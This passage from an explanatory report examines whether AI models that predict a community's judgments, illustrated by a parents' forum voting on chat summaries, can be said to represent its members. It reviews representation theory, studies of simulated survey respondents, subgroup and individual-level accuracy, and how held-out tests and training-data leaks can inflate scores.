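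The moderators also need many members for this test. With 500 in each group, the margin of error on the 22-point gap is about 5 points. If they only split the original panel of 100 into two groups of 50, the margin would be about 17 points, and the model's advantage would be barely distinguishable from zero.

A harder problem remains even in a well-designed test, because the case for endorsement depends on members knowing their own reasons. The people in the park gave fluent reasons for positions they had never held. Similarly, Ruth may believe that she objects to errors when she would object to any summary.

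The moderators can check this by asking Ruth, and other members who gave the same reason, to rate a summarizer that makes no mistakes. If most of them approve of it, the reason they endorsed probably did affect their judgment. If they still object, the model may have predicted their answers correctly but given a reason that they endorsed even though it had little to do with their judgment.

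## The view that prediction alone cannot represent people

Suppose the forum's model has passed every check so far. It correctly predicts that exactly 60% of the 20,000 parents approve of chat summaries, that Anna objects because of privacy, and that Ruth objects because she expects errors. The moderators announce that the forum approves and switch the summaries on.

People who hold the fifth view can accept all of this and still say that nobody has represented the parents. Ruth never asked the model to speak for her. She had no chance to object, abstain or propose a different question, such as whether parents must tell the teenager first. She couldn't try to persuade any of the 12,000 who approve. She couldn't withdraw, because she didn't know anyone was predicting her answer. On this view, representing people means acting with their authority and answering to them afterwards, and someone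 can predict their answers perfectly without doing either.

This view affects whether the moderators may act on the prediction without asking anyone. The dispute is therefore about more than the word "represent", even though no accuracy score can count against the view.

### Resembling a group and acting for it

Political theorists usually start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which distinguishes several senses in which someone can represent a group. *Political Representation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists four, and the forum's model does well on only some of them.

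| Sense of "represent" | What it requires | The forum's model |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Resembling the group | Yes, if its predictions are accurate |
| Symbolic | Acceptance by the group | Unknown until someone asks the members |
| Substantive | Acting in the group's interest and responding to its wishes | In part, since the verdict follows the majority's view but members can't change it |
| Formal | Authority from the group, and a way for the group to hold the representative to account | No |

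Comparing a model's predictions with held-out ratings tests whether they resemble the community's judgments. Asking members whether they endorse the predictions partly answers this view, because it tests whether they accept them. None of the earlier checks shows whether the model has the authority to speak for the community or is accountable to it.

Pitkin thought that descriptive representation left "no room for representation as accountability". A portrait can look exactly like Ruth, but she can't instruct or dismiss it. Pitkin also thought formal authority wasn't enough, because it sets no standard for what representatives do once they have it. An elected official who ignores the voters still holds office. In her own account, representatives act in people's interest and respond to their wishes, and those people remain capable of judging and acting for themselves.

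In English, "represent" can mean either acting on someone's behalf or portraying something. Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* points out that German uses *vertreten* for the first and *darstellen* for the second. The forum's model portrays the parents, but the moderators' announcement suggests that the model acted for them.

### Critiques of replacing participants with models

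Some objections to replacing people with models are about accuracy. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared answers from 3,200 people with those of four models that they ran in 2023. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers tested whether the models' answers were more like those of the members or the imitators.

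When asked what life is like for someone in the group, the models often sounded more like the outsiders. This held in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about being unable to see the faces of people at the border. The models also expressed a narrow range of opinions. In 100 attempts at a question, GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions.

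Wang and colleagues attribute the first fault to training text, which rarely identifies its author's group and often mentions a group only when outsiders are discussing it. But they did not find this fault when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, which is closer to rating an AI's behavior. A model that is given an interview with a member of the group also depends less on what outsiders write. Someone who thinks accurate prediction is enough can therefore take these findings as a reason for better tests.

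Wang and colleagues also argue that even if models could replace people, whether they *should* would remain an open question. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) develop this point in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, which reviews 16 proposals for using models in place of human participants, 13 of them papers or technical reports and three commercial products. Fourteen cited speed, eight cited lower costs, eight cited more diverse data and six cited protecting people from harm. Only one was critical of the idea overall.

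Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may overcome practical problems such as invented facts and missing minority opinions. Their deeper objection is that replacing participants with a model takes away their power to withhold information, drop out, complain or resist. This objection applies most strongly to the hope that models will make data more diverse, because simulating a group that researchers have long excluded still leaves its members with no say.

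An accurate model can even be used against the people it portrays. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, give the example of a simulation of immigrants. One government could use it to design better services, another could use it to find the harshest deportation strategy, and greater accuracy would help both. Similarly, a company could use the forum's model to find the wording that would draw the fewest complaints from parents like Anna. The parents have an interest in who uses the model and for what, and improving its predictions does not protect that interest.

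### A poll of AI agents about data centers

Wu, Han and Ren (2025), in *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, used language models to simulate a poll of two US counties about a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center. They created 1,000 simulated residents per county, whose ages, incomes and other characteristics matched census figures. Each received a profile of the county and the project and answered 13 questions. With GPT-5, 43.6% of the simulated residents of Taylor County, Texas, supported the project, about 2% opposed it and most of the rest were neutral. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, about 10% supported it and 15% opposed it.

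No resident of either county answered the questions. The only human data came from a national poll by Heatmap News, in which 44% of voters supported data centers and 42% opposed them. Wu and colleagues say these percentages aren't directly comparable with the simulated ones, because the populations and questions differed and the Heatmap poll had no neutral option, so they compared themes instead. In both the poll and the simulation, tax revenue was a leading benefit and water use a leading concern. Heatmap's respondents also valued jobs, while the simulated residents chose infrastructure upgrades, which Heatmap hadn't offered as an answer.

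This is very weak evidence about the two counties. The prompt already described the project's energy use, environmental effects and economic effects, so a model could name water and taxes without knowing anything about Taylor County. The results also depended heavily on the model. When Alibaba's Qwen-Max played the same county's residents, 91% of the simulated residents expected positive economic effects, compared with 20% for GPT-5. Whatever the real residents think, at least one of those figures is wrong by 35 points or more.

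Wu and colleagues spent $36.20 on the simulated polls and had planned to calibrate the results with a small survey of real people, but lacked the money for it. They warn in a disclosure that synthetic opinions may not substitute for a community's actual voices, and they present the method as an early screening tool. They also fairly object that public hearings often take place after developers have made major commitments. But the title describes AI as speaking for the community, and they write in the conclusion that the method brings in "the local community voice" and confirms a match with "real-world survey data". The study supports only a list of topics to raise with residents.

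Other simulated communities have been checked even less against real ones. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) had AI agents vote as communities in Chicago and Houston on 27 transit policies. They compared the winning policies with a travel-demand model's recommendations, not with residents' votes. The two broadly agreed, but the agents had seen the model's estimates before voting, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

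In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared eight fairly small models with 843 Americans who had rated affordable housing at two distances from their homes. When the housing was closer, support fell by 0.285 points more among owners than among renters on a four-point scale. The best model's estimate of this difference was 0.242. But its answers typically had only a tenth of the variance of people's answers within the same group, and changing the order of the questions shifted its estimate by 0.367, more than the difference itself.

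### Is resemblance what people ask for?

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who discuss an issue and make recommendations. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) ran two surveys in the UK, with 1,151 and 576 respondents, that asked people which of two invented assembly members would represent them better. The profiles listed seven characteristics, including age, gender and education, plus political party, concern about climate change or both.

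People preferred candidates who were like them, and shared politics mattered more than shared demographics. Party was by far the strongest factor for a general assembly. For a climate assembly, climate concern mattered most when profiles left out party, and party mattered most when profiles showed both. A model that gave each characteristic its own weight predicted 73% of new respondents' choices for the general assembly, compared with 63% for a rule that used party alone.

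These results favor predicting people's opinions over simulating them from demographics, as does another part of the study. The researchers drew panels of 40 from the 1,151 respondents, and panels that matched the whole group on all seven demographic characteristics reflected its views on climate change no better than random panels did. Similarly, matching a county's census figures, as in the data center poll, does not guarantee matching its residents' opinions.

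The experiments can't show that resemblance is all people want, because the survey question defined representation as similarity. It asked which person would better represent the respondent "as someone who shares a similar background, experiences, and concerns". Respondents also couldn't choose between a similar stranger and a less similar person they had elected. When the second survey asked what else would matter, the most common theme was how members would deliberate, including whether they would listen and keep an open mind. Only 27 of the 576 respondents mentioned it, but none of the profiles had covered it.

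### Treating the prediction as advice

The simplest reply is that the model needn't represent anyone. If the moderators treat the 60% as advice, they still make the decision, and members can hold them accountable for it. A right of appeal would let members challenge both the prediction and the decision. Luo and colleagues similarly ask that, before a simulation informs policy, the people affected receive its results in plain language, an account of what it can't capture and a formal chance to contest its interpretation. They also want a named person responsible for every important choice, and validation by someone other than the party that commissioned the simulation.

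This answers much of the objection if the appeal works in practice. If it takes 500 objections to force a vote but only one member in 20 reads the announcement, about 400 of the 8,000 opponents will hear of the decision, too few to force a vote even if all of them object. The moderators could fix this by writing to a random sample of members, but then they might as well ask the sample about the summaries in the first place.

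Simulations meant only as advice can also gain more authority than intended. Luo and colleagues warn that once an imperfect simulation enters the official record, people making later decisions may treat it as established fact. Officials who can't examine a model may also defer to it on questions about values.

Some uses avoid this because they don't depend on how many people hold a view. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of public consultation on city planning, concludes that a simulated audience can suggest which questions the public might ask but not how many people need to ask them. The forum's moderators could use a model this way to find objections, including Anna's and Ruth's, before asking members.

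### Consenting to a model of oneself

Another reply is to get the members' permission. *AI Automatons* (2025) distinguishes control over whether someone is simulated, over which of their characteristics the simulation covers, and over how its developers build it. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes agents that speak for their owners in a discussion, and the owners can inspect and correct what the agents said. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants helped build an agent that might make energy decisions for them, and they could ask the researcher to edit or delete the agent's description at any time.

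Such consent gives the model some authority, and the right to correct or delete it provides some accountability. But even with permission, an agent that misstates its owner's views serves the owner badly. Gudiño-Rosero treats accurate representation as a requirement for an agent to extend a citizen's participation. The co-design study also warns that people who help build an agent may come to trust it too much.

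Some members' consent to being modeled doesn't mean the community has consented. Suppose 4,000 of a forum's 20,000 members agree to have models of themselves, and 80% of them approve of chat summaries, perhaps because they like AI more than most parents do. Among the other 16,000, 55% approve, so overall approval is 60% (3,200 + 8,800 = 12,000 members). Even if the 4,000 models were accurate and authorized, they would give an approval rate of 80%. The moderators could correct for this by predicting the views of the other 16,000, but those members haven't consented.

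Withdrawing is difficult for a similar reason. Ruth can delete her interview, but a model can still predict her answer from what other parents said. If the model learned only from the 100 panel members, the other 19,900 have nothing to delete. A right to withdraw would have to cover the use of the prediction as well as the data behind it.

### Surveys and elected bodies

Surveys and legislatures also stand in for people nobody asked. If the moderators survey 100 members, the other 19,900 have no more say than if the moderators had used a model. Anyone who rejects the prediction because members didn't authorize it should also refuse to call the survey result the forum's decision. Holders of the fifth view can accept this and treat the survey as evidence of what people think, which the moderators must weigh. The survey still has one advantage over the model, because the people surveyed could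 refuse to answer or object to the question.

The comparison with elected bodies gives weaker support to the claim that a model can represent people. Legislators speak for people who voted against them or didn't vote, but those people can organize, complain and try to remove them at the next election.

Political theorists recognize representatives whom nobody elected. According to *Political Representation*, Wendy Salkin argues that people can become a group's informal representatives simply because an audience treats them as speaking for it. By that standard, the forum's model would represent the parents as soon as the moderators treated its output as the parents' voice. This counts against the strict claim that representation always requires authorization. But Salkin says explicitly that such treatment isn't authorization, and the model would get its influence from the moderators rather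 than the parents.

In Pitkin's reading of Edmund Burke, the 18th-century British politician, representatives speak for interests that exist whatever people think, so they needn't ask everyone. Burke told his voters that he owed them his judgment and would betray them by sacrificing it to their opinion. This view might justify an expert who decides what is good for the parents, but it gives little support to a model that predicts their opinions.

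Salkin's work offers a better defense of the model. She argues that someone unlike the members of a group may sometimes speak for them, for instance when they can't be present or when speaking up would endanger them. The 15-year-olds whose chats are at stake aren't members of the forum and have no vote. A prediction of their views would be better than no mention of them. But teenagers can answer questions, so the moderators would need a good reason not to ask them.

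## Does the model have to predict each member or only the group?

Even if the moderators treat a prediction only as advice, they have to decide how closely to check it. They want to know whether 60% of the parents approve of chat summaries, so they may not need a model that can identify Anna and Ruth as part of the other 40%.

People who check only the group's approval share argue that it doesn't depend on which members approve, so mistakes about individuals can cancel out and leave the share right. Critics reply that a model that can't tell members apart only reproduces the popular view, so nobody should describe its output as the members' judgments.

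### Splitting an answer into parts

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee split each answer into the item mean (the average human answer to that question) and the person's deviation from it. They then split the deviation into noise and a stable signal that would recur if the person answered again.

Suppose the forum's members rate chat summaries from 0 to 100 and the average is 60. Ruth gives a 20, a deviation of −40. A month later the average is still 60, but Ruth gives a 30, a deviation of −30. Judging from these two answers, her stable signal is about −35, and noise moved each answer by about 5 points. If she rates most AI behaviors about 10 points below average, then about 10 of the 35 points reflect her general attitude and the other 25 are specific to chat summaries.

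Members' deviations from the group average add up to zero, so a model that predicts none of them can still get the average exactly right. This is a good argument for checking only the group. The distribution of ratings also doesn't depend on who gave which rating, so a model that predicted the right mix of ratings but swapped two members' ratings would still get the distribution exactly right.

Ahn and colleagues test whether a model can tell people apart by subtracting the item mean from both the real answers and the predictions, then calculating the squared correlation between the two sets of deviations. A score of 0% means the predictions give no information about how people differ, and 100% means the predicted deviations rise and fall exactly with the real ones.

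### How well models tell people apart

Ahn, Mao and Lee calculated this score for four public datasets, mostly using predictions that earlier researchers had released. One dataset comes from *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which tested digital twins in new studies. The item-mean baseline in the table predicts that each participant will give the average answer of the others. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and its exact definition varies by row.

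| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | Deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 US election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Questionnaire with repeated questions | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Digital twins in new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| 40 social science studies | A model trained on 170 other studies | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

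The baseline, which uses no information about the individual, beat the model every time.

Human inconsistency doesn't explain the low scores. In the second dataset, the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variance in their deviations was stable. That is the noise ceiling for this score, and the model's 5.3% is about 9% of it.

Most of the stable variance (54.8 of 61.2 points) came from people's views on particular questions, such as Ruth's dislike of chat summaries. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of this question-specific part, and the model recovered about 10%.

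Giving the model more information about each person helped a little. In the digital-twin data, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the deviations with no description of the person, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record of earlier surveys. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained between 2.2% and 3.4%. A simple regression on the same records explained 9.0%, although it could also learn from other participants' answers to each question. The records held more information about individuals than the language models used.

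In the digital-twin data, training GPT-4.1 on human answers brought the spread of its answers closer to the human spread but made its individual predictions worse. The spread rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, while the question-specific variance that the model recovered fell from 4.3 points to 1.7. Checking only the spread would have shown a clear improvement.

These results support the critics, with two reservations. First, no one yet knows the item mean or the most common answer for a new AI behavior, so a model that predicts only what is popular is still useful there. Across 133 questions in the digital-twin data, GPT-4.1's average answers correlated at 0.77 with the human averages. Second, the tested models are at least about a year old. The combined simulation by Park and colleagues, which used a newer model, did beat the most common answer on survey questions.

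Published evaluations rarely include a check that could reveal the problem. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used predictions of this kind. Thirty-five tested only averages, and 11 also tested the spread. The other six compared predictions with each participant's answers over several questions, but none of them included the item-mean baseline.

All six used average error or average agreement, and a model can score well on either without distinguishing people. Dahiya's *Mind the Gaps* (2026) calls one such score the settled measure of individual-level accuracy. The score is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range. Dahiya also notes that a model can score well on it while losing the population's variety. For example, if real answers are spread evenly across the whole numbers from 1 to 7, a model that always predicts 4 is off by 1.71 points on average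 and scores 1 − 1.71/6 = 0.71.

### Two tests for individual accuracy

The moderators can use their held-out ratings to run both tests this research suggests. One compares the model's error with that of a baseline, the item mean. The baseline prediction for each panel member is the average of the other 99 members' ratings of the case.

The other is a shuffle test, in which the moderators repeatedly give each member's prediction to a different member and score the predictions again. If the score doesn't drop, the model has learned nothing about individuals. In the digital-twin data, the share of deviations explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036% in 10,000 reshuffles. GPT-4.1's predictions did contain some information about individual participants, but its errors about the averages, 8.6 points on a typical question, reduced its accuracy more than this information improved it.

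The four imaginary models from the forum's chat-summary question show what shuffling can detect. The first model is also the baseline.

| What the model does | Correct | Correct after shuffling | Approval share it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts "approve" for everyone | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Assigns "approve" at random to 60% of members | 52% | 52% | 60% |
| Takes 2,000 approvers for opponents and 2,000 opponents for approvers | 80% | 52% | 60% |
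| Takes 4,000 approvers for opponents | 80% | 48% | 40% |

The model in the last row passes both tests but still predicts the opposite of the forum's verdict. Showing that a model can tell members apart therefore doesn't replace checking the approval share.

A drop after shuffling might also mean only that the model uses group labels, such as a member's age or political party. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, tested for this by giving eleven open-weight models a real respondent's answers to eight survey questions with a different respondent's demographic profile. On a Pew survey about economic inequality, the predictions reproduced 36% of the real differences between groups when grouped by the profile in the prompt, but only 12% when grouped by the actual characteristics of the people who gave the answers. The models therefore relied more on the labels than on the answers.

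The forum's moderators can test whether the model predicts more than group averages by shuffling its predictions only among members of the same group, such as parents of teenagers. If the score drops, the predictions contain information about individual members beyond their group label.

### Why the abortion predictions were better

The abortion study by Fish and colleagues seems to contradict these low scores. GPT-4o was right on 83.3% of the pairs that compared two people's ratings of the same statement. The item mean would score 50% on those pairs.

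Part of the gap comes from the metric. If predictions and answers follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, then

share of pairs in the right order = ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

Explaining 4.4% of the variance means r is 0.21, which puts about 57% of pairs in the right order, still far below 83.3%. Fish and colleagues also left out pairs with equal ratings, which are the hardest to separate, but that is unlikely to account for the remaining gap.

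The information given to the model probably matters more. GPT-4o saw between 57 and 868 words that each participant had written about abortion, not counting the explanations of their ratings, along with their ratings of four other statements on the subject. The digital twins were given records of personality, cognitive tasks and economic preferences, which often had little to do with the question. In the questionnaire with repeated questions, the model recovered 13.4 points of the question-specific variance on ten items about policy support, and 0.4 points on 29 other items. People's answers were about equally stable on both sets. Two of the abortion statements were nearly identical, which made some ratings easier to predict.

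The forum's panel members resemble the participants in the abortion study, since each has rated 40 other cases of AI behavior. The other 19,900 members have rated no cases, so the model may have little more than a profile for each of them. A good score for predicting individual panel members therefore doesn't show that the model can predict individuals across the forum.

### Jury learning

Predicting individuals also lets the moderators choose whose judgments count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for classifiers that detect toxic comments. These classifiers usually learn the majority's label for each comment, and who makes up that majority depends on the training data.

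In jury learning, a developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would score a new comment, and averages their scores. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and returns the median jury's score. It can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict, so a moderator can see how much the verdict depends on the jury's makeup.

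The system models individual raters so that no group appears to hold a single opinion. It combines a language model, which represents the comment, with the kind of recommender system that predicts how a viewer will like a film. Gordon and colleagues trained it on a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated 107,620 comments from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. They tested it on 5,000 comments it had not seen:

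- A standard classifier, which gives one score per comment, missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average.
- A version of the jury model that knew only the raters' groups missed by 0.81.
- The full model, which also learned from each rater's earlier ratings, missed by 0.61.

The standard classifier's error was 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters, while the full model's was 0.62 and 0.65. This is good evidence that ratings of similar cases reveal more about a person than group membership does. But the standard classifier had to predict each comment's average score, so it is a weaker baseline than the actual average, and the full model might not beat the actual average by as much.

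Predicting individual ratings also improved predictions of the group's average. For 550 comments rated by ten people each, the full model missed the average rating by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. The benefit is largest in small groups, where the average depends heavily on who gave the ratings, and would shrink for an average over all 20,000 parents.

Gordon and colleagues asked volunteer moderators of Discord and Reddit communities to compose juries for an imaginary platform. The share of non-White members in the moderators' juries was 2.9 times that in the training data, and the new composition changed 14% of the classifications.

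### When the overall share is enough

If the moderators will switch chat summaries on for everyone or for no one, and the membership is fixed, they need only the overall approval share. Ahn and colleagues also accept this, because estimating a population's average doesn't require reconstructing each person. This use calls for the check on predicted shares, over many cases.

The overall share isn't enough when a decision depends on particular groups of members within the forum. Suppose half of the members have teenagers and half have only younger children. The overall share is 60% in every column below.

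| Members | Actual approval | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 parents of younger children | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| 10,000 parents of teenagers | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| All 20,000 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Model A makes the two halves look alike and Model B reverses them, but a check of the overall share would pass both. Three kinds of decision would then go wrong:

- **A verdict for one group.** If the rule applies only to parents of teenagers, most of them object, but both models predict that most approve.
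- **A minority veto.** If the forum's rules require a majority in each half, the parents of teenagers should block the summaries. Model A finds no objection, and Model B attributes the veto to the wrong parents.
- **A changed membership.** If the children grow up until 16,000 of the 20,000 members have teenagers, and parents' views depend on their child's age, actual approval falls to 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48%. Model A still predicts 60%, and Model B predicts 69%.

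All three require accurate shares for each group but not accurate predictions for each member. Proportional representation requires more, because it depends on whether the same people object each time. Suppose the moderators make five decisions and 60% of members approve each one. If the same 8,000 parents object every time, they lose all five. If objections to the five decisions are unrelated, only about 205 parents (0.4⁵, or about 1%) lose all five. The approval shares are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires a model of how each member's judgments on different decisions are related. The fairness guarantee in generative social choice also requires this, because it concerns groups of people who would all prefer the same missing statement.

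Models seem to be poor at reproducing such combinations. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared whole sets of answers on two US social surveys by measuring how far each real respondent was from the most similar simulated one. In the main settings, all six language models did worse than a method that drew each answer at random from the overall human shares, ignoring any link between answers.

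### Recent evidence on subgroups

Errors like those of Models A and B are common. In a working draft, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had language models answer 30 policy questions as the 17,673 respondents to a 2021 US election survey. The table shows the median error in predicted support, in percentage points.

| Model | All respondents | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
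|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.7 | 11.8 | 15.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |

The overall error is smaller than the error for any party, so mistakes about different parties must often have cancelled out. The newer model matched the older one on overall error but was much worse for Democrats and Republicans, a change that the overall figure alone would not have shown.

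*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Morris and others. Their simulated respondents came within about 4 points of the overall result on one frequently polled question but missed subgroup results by more than 10 points on average.

Wang and colleagues examined differences between groups directly, using the Pew survey and another on national identity. They counted only differences of at least five points that were clear in the human data. Even when given each respondent's demographic profile and eight earlier answers, the typical model missed 55% of these differences. The differences it predicted were about a fifth of their real size, and of those that were clear in its predictions, about one in nine went in the wrong direction. For instance, Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible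 for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so.

In the Pew survey, the models reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but 22% of the differences in their attitudes. A conventional statistical model that learned from other respondents' answers reproduced 92% and 77%, respectively. Approval of an AI's behavior is an attitude, so the 22% figure is the relevant one for the forum. Larger and newer models did better, and the best of them, including commercial models, reproduced about 60% of all the differences in the survey, compared with 82% for the statistical model.

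Checking subgroups takes more human ratings. A panel of 100 would include only about 50 parents of teenagers, so the margin of error on their approval share would be about 14 points. Partial pooling, an older statistical method, reduces this error without a language model. It moves each group's estimate toward the pattern across all groups, and moves it further when the group has few respondents.

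Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, compared the two approaches on a Korean survey of media use with 8,675 respondents, divided into 14 groups by age and sex. Partial pooling with 100 respondents was as accurate as averaging each group separately with about 400. Under Kim's preregistered comparison rule, neither of two ways of adding simulated respondents reliably beat partial pooling. In a later exploratory analysis, adding the simulated rates as a predictor in the pooling model improved estimates for groups with no real respondents. The improvement appeared at every sample size for one language model and only at the smallest sizes for the other. The survey questions were about the use of services such as YouTube, which may be easier to simulate than moral judgments.

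The study also shows how a model can fail when a community's members differ from the people it simulates. The simulated panel included nobody under 19, so its "teenagers" were all 19, while the survey's were aged 10 to 19. The model's estimates fit real 19-year-olds far better than the survey's teenagers as a whole. The forum's moderators can check for such gaps before running a model by listing the groups in their membership and counting how many people in each have supplied data.

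## Does accuracy on known cases carry over to new AI behaviors?

The moderators can review their cases as well as their members by listing the kinds of AI behavior the panel has rated. Suppose that in all 50 cases an assistant gives a parent private information about a child, such as a summary of her chats, her location or her search history, and that the model predicts the ten withheld cases well. Then a company offers the forum an assistant that reads a 14-year-old's messages, concludes that his classmates are bullying him, and emails the school without asking anyone.

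Nobody has tested the model on anything like the school case. In every rated case the information went to a parent who had asked for it, so the ratings can't show how much members care about who receives the information or whether the assistant asks first. The model may still predict the school case correctly, because its training text includes a lot about parents and schools. But the test didn't measure that knowledge, since each withheld case closely resembled some of the 40 the model had seen.

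### What a held-out test can withhold

Researchers use "held out" for several different ways of dividing the data.

| What the moderators withhold | What the score tests | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Answers: some ratings by members whose other ratings the model sees | Filling gaps in a known person's record | "Panel members would rate the cases they skipped this way" |
| People: every rating by some members | Moving from the panel to other members | "Members outside the panel would judge these same cases this way" |
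| Cases: every rating of some randomly chosen cases | Moving to similar cases | "The panel would judge another case of a familiar kind this way" |
| Topics: every case in a category | Moving to other kinds of behavior | "The panel would judge a kind of behavior it has never rated this way" |
| Dates: cases that people rate only after the predictions are final | Predicting with no chance of having seen the answers | "This model would predict the next survey" |

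Fish and colleagues withheld answers in their abortion test, Gudiño and colleagues withheld people, and the forum's test withholds random cases. Predicting that the forum would approve of the email to the school requires more generalization than any of these tests, because most members are outside the panel and nobody has rated this kind of behavior.

The moderators can test the model on unfamiliar behavior by withholding one category of cases at a time. Suppose they collect ratings of ten cases in each of five categories: private information, schoolwork, health advice, spending money and contacting outsiders. When they withhold ten cases at random, the predicted approval shares differ from the panel's by 6 points on average. When they withhold each category in turn, the errors are 7, 8, 9, 12 and 24 points, an average of 12. The error is largest for contacting outsiders, so if the model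 predicts that 60% approve of the email, the actual share could be 36%.

Five results are also weak evidence about a sixth category. The moderators have 50 cases but only five measurements of how well the model predicts judgments about an unfamiliar kind of behavior, and those range from 7 to 24 points.

### How leaks inflate a score

A test is too easy if information about the withheld answers has reached the model. Published surveys are an obvious source, because language models train on much of the public internet. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that a test score will overstate how well a model predicts new questions if the tested questions were in its training data and the new ones weren't. They cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, and only one of those studies used new scenarios.

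Outsiders can seldom check for such leaks, because the companies behind the largest models usually disclose only the date their training data ends. Searching for a question's exact wording also misses some leaks. According to *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), paraphrased and translated test questions get through the usual filters and still raise scores.

Some researchers look for signs of memorization in the predictions themselves. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) used a survey that had been public since early 2024, and three of its four models had training data from after that date. The researchers reasoned that a model that had memorized the survey would predict nearly exact figures for each country. They also altered or removed information in the prompts to see how the predictions changed. This approach can rule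 out perfect recall, but a vague memory of the results could still improve the predictions.

Near-duplicate questions cause a similar problem within a single dataset. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), which simulated people's attitudes to retirement, removed survey questions from the simulated people's profiles that overlapped in meaning with the questions to be predicted. Without this step, the average error can hide how badly a model does on unfamiliar cases. Suppose four of the forum's ten withheld cases have a near-duplicate among the other 40. If the model is off by 2 points on those four and by 11 on the other six, its average error is only 7.4 points.

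A test can sometimes fairly include answers to related questions, because a model in real use may have them too. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* withheld 14 questions from a Taiwanese election survey but gave the models at least one related answer for each. The best model got 52% right, compared with 47% for always giving the most common answer. The models averaged 67% on which party would best improve welfare but only 23% on whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification. A conventional model trained on other respondents got 56% on the latter question. The prompts also included population-wide answer distributions, which would not exist for an AI behavior that no one has rated.

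A third kind of leak occurs when the model that predicts the answers also writes the cases. It will tend to write situations typical of its training text and describe them with the details it uses to judge them. The answers may also fall mostly on one side. Dahiya, whose company sells audience simulations, had a language model turn people's public writing into survey questions with known answers. The answer was on the "agree" side in 90% of the questions with a scale, so a rule that always predicted agreement would have looked very accurate. He corrected this by including a positive and a negative wording of each question. The moderators can avoid the problems of model-written cases by taking cases from real logs or having members write them.

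### Evidence on new questions

The largest test on new questions used GPT-4.1 to create digital twins, which predict a person's answers from that person's earlier ones. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions to join 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between predicted and real answers averaged about 0.2. In an earlier test of the same kind of twins, mostly on well-known surveys and experiments, reported accuracy was 88% of the human ceiling.

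Those two figures measure different things, so they don't show that accuracy collapsed on new questions. The 88% is the twins' accuracy of 72% divided by how accurately people repeated their own answers, which raises any model's score. On the new studies, the twins' accuracy was no lower, at 75%, but random answers would have scored 63%, and the same model scored 73% with no information about the person. Ahn, Mao and Lee also found, in a variance analysis, that such models explained few of the differences between people on either kind of question, so the twins probably never distinguished people well, even on familiar questions.

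Two experiments on the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option, provide better evidence that familiarity matters. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment and none in a newly designed one, probably because the training data included descriptions of the classic experiment.

The twins' answers were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of the people they stood for, and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. A model with the same bias would overstate the forum's approval of AI behaviors in general. The moderators can detect this by averaging the errors with their signs, so that a prediction 8 points too high cancels one 8 points too low. An average well above zero would mean that the model tends to predict too much approval.

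The Baltimore survey, for which Bafna and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, gives the most encouraging evidence. The simulation ranked the new questions by average answer with a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for two statistical baselines built from the previous year's answers. It also ranked the questions by how much city and county residents differed, with a correlation of 0.88, as high as that between two random halves of the respondents. It did much worse at ranking them by how much conservatives and liberals differed (0.08), but those differences were so small that the correlation between the two halves was only 0.35.

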